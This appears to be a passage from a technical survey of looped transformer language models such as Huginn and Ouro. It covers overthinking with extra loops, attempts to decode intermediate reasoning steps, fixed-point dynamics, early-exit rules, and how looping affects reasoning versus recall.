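The loop count still depends on the two thresholds, and it may not measure steps alone. The models are less confident about long chains even at their best, so the entropy takes longer to fall below 3, and some of the extra loops could come from lower confidence rather than additional hops. The first loop at which the correct answer is the model's top prediction would be a more direct measure.

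### When extra loops do harm

Stopping matters because the models overthink, losing confidence in the correct answer when they run too many loops. Kohli and colleagues measured confidence as the correct entity's score minus that of its strongest competitor. This margin rose over the first loops, peaked and then fell steadily, on both short and long chains. The peak was lower on longer chains, so a smaller drop was enough to make their answers wrong. This limits how long a chain the model can follow by running extra loops, because its confidence may start to fall soon after it finds the answer.

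The decline was much slower in the model trained with a varying number of loops. Input injection, which helped on other tasks, didn't solve the problem. The results also depended partly on chance. In five runs of a five-loop model with standard weight initialization, two showed no overthinking, but only one of those two could also solve longer chains with extra loops.

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* works out mathematically how extra loops can first help and then hurt in a simplified model trained on graph connectivity. Each loop triples the distance over which information has spread, but also weakens the part of the state that depends on the graph. After t loops, the state is

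H_t = E + γ^{(3^t − 1)/2} (P^{3^t} − E)

P is a matrix that spreads information to neighbouring nodes, and E is a matrix with the same value for every pair of nodes. Training makes γ slightly less than 1 because the information has not finished spreading by the last training loop, and weakening the incomplete result reduces the average error. If γ is 0.999, the graph-dependent part keeps 99% of its strength after three loops, 69% after six and 4% after eight. By then, unconnected nodes look almost the same as connected ones.

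In the simplified model, training with more loops brings γ closer to 1, which widens the range of loop counts that work. This fits the advantage of Kohli and colleagues' eight-loop model over the six-loop one. But the simplified model has no softmax or feed-forward part, and nobody has shown that a chain of stored facts fades for the same reason.

In Li and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, the accuracy of an ordinary looped model peaked at 62.2% and fell to 58.1% when it ran for four times as long. They then looked at puzzles that both this model and their own improved one had solved within 36 updates. After another 36 updates, the ordinary model had lost 19.7% of these solutions, while the improved model had kept them all. The ordinary model's state nearly settled after it solved a puzzle, changing by 3% per update, but the changes later grew to 10%.

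Varying the number of training loops also helped in the machine-simulation task of Zhou and colleagues. They trained some models with exactly four more loops than inputs and others with a random number from zero to eight more, so the average was the same. On 32 inputs, the random-loop models got 85.6% of the final answers right at loop 64, compared with 30.0% for the fixed-loop models. The fixed-loop models did better at loop 36, where they gave their answers in training, with 94.0% right compared with 87.3%.

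Zhou and colleagues also adapted Bansal and colleagues' method against overthinking, training only the last part of each run of random length. Only one of three models learned the task, and its accuracy fell from 100% to 26.6% by loop 96. When training covered the whole run, with the same random loop counts, all three models learned the task and were still 97.9% accurate at loop 64.

Pretrained language models also differ in how they respond to extra loops. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) reports that Ouro-1.4B's next-token accuracy on mathematics prompts fell from 60.5% to 58.0% when it ran two loops beyond its training depth, while Huginn's accuracy levelled off without falling.

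## Pretrained looped language models

Most of the models discussed so far learned a synthetic task with known intermediate values. Looped language models instead learn to predict the next token of ordinary text, a task with no specified algorithm or number of steps. Most of the evidence on whether their loops still act as algorithmic steps comes from two models, Huginn and Ouro.

### Huginn and Ouro

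Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) introduced Huginn in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Ouro comes from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. They differ in almost every design choice that matters here:

| | Huginn | Ouro |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.5 billion | 1.4 or 2.6 billion |
| Layers that loop | 4, with 2 before and 2 after that run once | All 24 or 48 |
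| Loops in training | Random, 32 on average | 8 at first, then 4 |
| Starting state | Random noise | The embedded prompt |
| Input injection | Yes | No |
| Predictions scored in training | After the last loop | After every loop |

Ouro was cut from eight loops to four because training was unstable. Huginn was trained with gradients computed through only the last eight loops of each forward pass, to save memory.

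Both models can stop early. Huginn stops when the change in its output from one loop to the next falls below 0.0005, which requires no extra training. Ouro adds up the exit probabilities from its gate and stops once the total reaches a chosen threshold. With probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 and a threshold of 0.7, it stops after loop 3.

The models also differ in how many layers each loop contains. One loop of Ouro has as many layers as a complete small language model, so it could contain several steps of a calculation. Huginn's loop has only four layers, about as many as a single hop took in the permutation walks, so Huginn is the better model for testing whether each loop performs one step.

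### Decoding Huginn's arithmetic

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such steps as Huginn answered questions like "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". Their prompt gave four solved examples and told the model to return only the final answer, so it had to do any intermediate work in its hidden state. Huginn ran for 16 loops and answered only 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly.

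For the main test, they kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. They decoded the state after each loop and recorded each digit's rank among the possible next tokens, ordered from most to least probable. If the model worked step by step, 6 should have moved up the ranking before 7.

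Lu and colleagues used two decoding methods, the logit lens and what they call the coda lens, which first passes the state through Huginn's last two layers. Both gave similar results. The digits for the intermediate result and the final answer moved up together in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. At around loop 6, their order reversed for most questions. They suggest that the model might be re-evaluating the answer using the intermediate result, but they did not test this.

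The test is weaker than it looks because it compared the intermediate result with the word "the". Huginn's predictions presumably shift toward numbers early on, which would move every digit up the list. In one example, the five most likely tokens after eight loops were 3, 2, 8, 5 and 1. Tracking an unrelated digit would have shown whether the intermediate result rose more than other digits.

The missing chain has at least four possible explanations. The decoding methods may be too weak, Huginn's training may discourage fixed steps, text may have no single correct intermediate state, or the model may refine an answer instead of executing steps.

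### What a different lens finds

Lu and colleagues' results depend heavily on the decoding method. At the fourth looped layer, the logit lens produced words such as "friendships", while the coda lens produced digits from the same state. At the first looped layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answers". The researchers therefore chose the most readable layer for each method. They acknowledge that both methods could have missed a subtler chain.

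*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* gives an example of a lens missing a concept in Ouro. The Jacobian lens estimates how small changes in one state affect a later state on average, and uses this to translate the first state into a form the output layer can read. Ouro was asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, in a prompt that didn't name Italy. The first three loops seemed to contain only punctuation when the lens translated their states to the end of the last loop, but meaningful content was readable from loop 2 when it translated each state to the end of its own loop.

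Finding Italy does not by itself show a chain, which would have Italy in one loop and the euro in a later one. Ouro appears to rebuild the same concept in every loop. It converts its conclusions into an output-like format at the end of each loop, and the next loop converts them back.

On permutation walks, linear probes found many hops that the logit lens missed, which is another reason to distrust negative results from the logit lens. Nobody seems to have probed for or patched the intermediate results on Lu and colleagues' questions, so it remains a serious possibility that Huginn computes these results and the logit lens fails to detect them.

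### Random loop counts and truncated gradients

Huginn's training may also discourage a fixed sequence of steps. The model has no information about whether a run will last 20 loops or 50, so training favors reaching a good answer early and keeping it. In a 32-loop run, gradients cover only loops 25 to 32, so training can't directly reinforce storing a value at loop 5 for use at loop 30.

Random loop counts alone don't prevent multi-step computation, since Kohli and colleagues' model learned chains of 19 facts with a varying number of loops. The truncated gradients may matter more. In Zhou and colleagues' machine-simulation task, fewer models succeeded when training covered only the last part of each run. But these models were small and had a target for every step of the machine, so the result may not apply to text.

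Ouro doesn't have a random loop count, but its training creates a different obstacle because the loss, as in PonderNet, penalizes any loop that holds only an intermediate result. Retrofitting a language model with supervised states did produce one hop per loop, so pretraining on text doesn't rule out such steps. Training copies of Huginn on the same text with fixed or random loop counts and with full or truncated gradients could separate the possible causes.

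### Text without a correct intermediate state

Even a simple calculation can be done in more than one way. Lu and colleagues' prompts include the solved example (5 + 1) + 1 = 7. Working from left to right gives an intermediate result of 6, but adding the two 1s first gives 2. A model could also have memorized the answer. A test that looks only for the 6 would miss both alternatives.

Most text has no agreed list of steps for choosing the next word, so training on it is less likely to make a model adopt one procedure than training on permutation walks is. The model may also represent intermediate values in a form that doesn't correspond to any token. Geiping and colleagues plotted how Huginn's state moved over its loops. For some tokens, including a number in a maths problem, the state followed a regular orbit. For others it drifted steadily in one direction, which could serve to count loops.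 They did not test whether the model uses either pattern.

This explanation can't cover every case. The riddle about Italy has an obvious intermediate concept, and Ouro represents it. It would be better to look for a chain using questions like this, which have few plausible routes to the answer.

### Fixed points and small refinements

The remaining explanation is that the loops improve an answer without producing a series of different intermediate results. Huginn's design is suited to this. Geiping and colleagues compare the design to gradient descent, which applies the same update repeatedly and needs the data each time.

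Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped language models on 256 maths word problems and measured how far each layer's state was from its state after 128 loops. The states settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro.

In the models that settled, each layer had its own fixed point. Suppose a block consists of layer A followed by layer B, and a full loop leaves the state x unchanged, so B(A(x)) = x. The state between the layers is y = A(x). Running B and then A on y gives A(B(A(x))) = A(x) = y, so y also repeats, although it can be very different from x. Once settled, the model goes through the same sequence of states in every loop.

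Blayney and colleagues also found that each loop repeats stages seen in ordinary transformers. In ordinary transformers, early layers often mix information between tokens, middle layers hold the most useful representations for answering questions, and later layers refine the prediction. Ouro goes through similar stages in every loop, with an attention pattern similar to Llama's. In the retrofitted models, the layers outside the loop handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn's attention pattern didn't match that of any ordinary model the researchers knew of. Its states became more useful for answering multiple-choice questions over about ten loops, then stopped improving.

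Repeated stages don't rule out an algorithm, because a program that follows pointers also does the same kind of work at every step. In the Ouro steering experiment, the same block could follow more transfers of a letter when a learned map changed its state. The fixed points are stronger evidence against an algorithm, but only in the late loops, because the earlier computation can't be inferred from a settled state.

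Convergence can occur without training. Blayney and colleagues tested models with random weights and found that input injection was enough to produce stable fixed points with most normalization schemes they tried. Part of Huginn's tendency to converge may therefore come from its architecture rather than a learned method of refinement.

*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a 12-layer model with three successive loops. Within each loop, the changes to the state shrank rapidly over 5 to 10 repetitions. The state changed much more when it passed from one loop to the next. The paper describes this as small refinements within a larger drift.

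They also describe successive updates as increasingly orthogonal (closer to right angles), but the cosine between them settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or roughly 50 to 60 degrees, so each update still continued partly in the direction of the last. The size of an update also doesn't show what it does, since replacing one node of a walk with the next might move the state only a little. The measurements are averages over tokens of ordinary text, with no known intermediate values to compare them with.

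### When the next token is settled

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) compares eight models from four families. For each token a model wrote, the researchers found the first loop after which the model's most likely choice no longer changed. In six of the eight models, including all four versions of Ouro, 76 to 89% of tokens had settled by loop 1. Most of the later change in the output probabilities didn't affect which token was most likely.

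In Huginn, only 33% of tokens had settled by loop 1, and it took 8 to 11 loops to reach 90%. This may be partly because a token has passed through only 8 layers by the end of loop 1, compared with 14 to 48 in the six models that settle early. Depth can't be the whole explanation, because LoopUS, a converted version of Qwen3-1.7B, applies 28 layers by then, and only 33% of its tokens had settled. After one more loop, 96% had settled.

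*Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) explains how scores can keep changing after the answer has stopped changing. If answer A leads B by 4 points and a loop adds 3 to both, the lead stays the same. A change can also increase the lead. In both Huginn and Ouro, accounting for the direction of these changes made it possible to show much earlier in the run that the answer would stay the same. The method needs the completed run, so it explains stability after the fact and can't serve as a stopping rule.

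Ouro's answers can still change between loops on ambiguous questions. Its developers asked it whether pairs of Quora questions had the same meaning, and only 36% of its answers were the same after loop 2 and loop 4. They interpret this as evidence that later loops do real reasoning. But with two possible answers, even unrelated guesses would often agree about half the time. Agreement of 36% suggests the model may have favoured "true" in one loop and "false" in the other, which wouldn't require any further reasoning about the individual pairs.

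Refinement is the best explanation for most tokens, since once the model predicts the right word, the only improvement left is to raise that word's probability. It is less convincing for the few tokens that require a calculation. The model could perform real steps of the calculation on those tokens with little effect on the averages.

### Do harder problems take more loops?

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* tests whether harder problems need more loops, as they should if each loop were a step, using MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the number of times a model changed its most likely token varied by less than 0.08 per token, and the share of tokens whose hidden states settled varied by less than 3 percentage points. The exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where changes rose from 1.3 to 1.7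 per token as the numbers grew from one digit to three.

Hard problems may still take extra computation despite the MATH result, because the models write out their solutions and can spend more tokens on a hard problem instead of more loops per token. Many tokens are also routine words or symbols, even in a difficult solution.

Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn's early stopping rule on questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, but let the model answer in free text. Huginn used an average of 3.5 more loops per token on moral scenarios than on high school mathematics. Although a maths solution has clearer steps, each of its tokens may be easier to predict. The rule therefore seems to measure how quickly the model's prediction of the next token settles, much as ponder time did when Graves's networks processed Wikipedia text.

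The number of loops that help also depends on the amount of text in the prompt. On a set of science questions, Huginn stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no solved examples, after about 20 loops with one example, and after 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples. The questions were the same, so the model probably used the extra loops to make use of the examples.

*Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* (2026) reports that Ouro's exit gate, which was meant to match loops to difficulty, stops most tokens at loop 2 or 3, depending on the threshold, and that neighbouring tokens usually stop at similar depths. The paper attributes this to a training term that rewards the gate for spreading each token's exit probability across the loops. If the gate gave each of the four loops a probability of 0.25, a threshold of 0.4 would stop every token at loop 2 and a threshold of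 0.7 at loop 3, regardless of difficulty.

The gate's second stage of training, which trains it to predict whether another loop would reduce the error, helps somewhat. On MMLU, Ouro-1.4B scores 60.4% with two loops and 66.7% with three, so giving a random half of the questions two loops and the rest three should score about 63.6%. At the same average of 2.5 loops, the gate scored about 64% before the second stage and 66% after it, so it evidently has some information about which questions need another loop. However, the simpler rule of stopping when the hidden state barely changes scored within one or two percentage points of the trained gate. Popescu and colleagues found that the gate was competitive with simple rules on six multiple-choice tests, but not consistently better.

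### Reasoning and recall

More loops seem to help with multi-step questions more than with recall, although the difference is less clear than Geiping and colleagues suggest. Huginn's score on SciQ, a set of science questions that mostly require recall, rose from 84.8% with 4 loops to 93.6% with 16 and then stopped improving. But its score on OpenBookQA, which they also describe as requiring less reasoning, rose from 24.0% with 16 loops to 38.8% with 32.

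Their strongest evidence comes from GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. When Huginn wrote out its reasoning, it solved 34.8% of them with 32 loops and none with one. These loops improved each token of a written solution, so they didn't replace the written steps. Lu and colleagues made the model answer directly, and extra loops then achieved very little:

| Loops | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
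|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K without written steps (%) | 3.1 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

If each loop could carry out one step of a solution, 32 loops should be plenty for problems that people solve in a few steps.

Tasks are also harder to compare when the model writes out its answers. A version of Ouro-1.4B trained for reasoning solved 2.2% of olympiad problems with one loop and 71.6% with four, while the base model's MMLU score rose only from 41.2% to 67.5%. Olympiad solutions are long, so even a slightly higher chance of error at each token can ruin one. The larger gain may come from making fewer such errors rather than from taking more hidden steps.

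Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, provide a more controlled comparison. They trained looped and ordinary language models on the same text and tested them on several kinds of questions. The reasoning exercises included copying words and following variable assignments, such as finding c when a = 3, b = 8 and c = a. These are the results for their larger models:

| Model | Different layers | Layers applied | Recall of facts (F1 score) | Reasoning exercises (%) | Maths word problems (%) |
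|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 18.6 | 34.6 | 13.6 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 17.3 | 35.4 | 5.4 |
| All 12 layers looped twice | 12 | 24 | 15.3 | 41.2 | 3.3 |
| Middle 4 of 12 layers looped four times | 12 | 24 | 17.0 | 39.9 | 6.9 |
| Ordinary | 4 | 4 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 2.2 |
| All 4 layers looped six times | 4 | 24 | 15.1 | 33.8 | 3.4 |

With 12 different layers, looping improved performance on the reasoning exercises and slightly reduced recall. With four, it improved both, though reasoning improved much more. Looping helped far less on word problems, where both 12-layer looped models did much worse than the ordinary 24-layer model. Solving these problems takes several steps and knowledge of language and arithmetic, and a model with fewer parameters may lack the knowledge to carry out the steps.

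Ouro's developers found a similar split in small models trained on invented facts. Looping didn't increase how much information a model could store, which stayed at about two bits per parameter. But looped models needed fewer training examples to learn to answer questions that chain three facts together. On MMLU, they also found larger gains from extra loops in subjects that depend more on reasoning than on knowledge.
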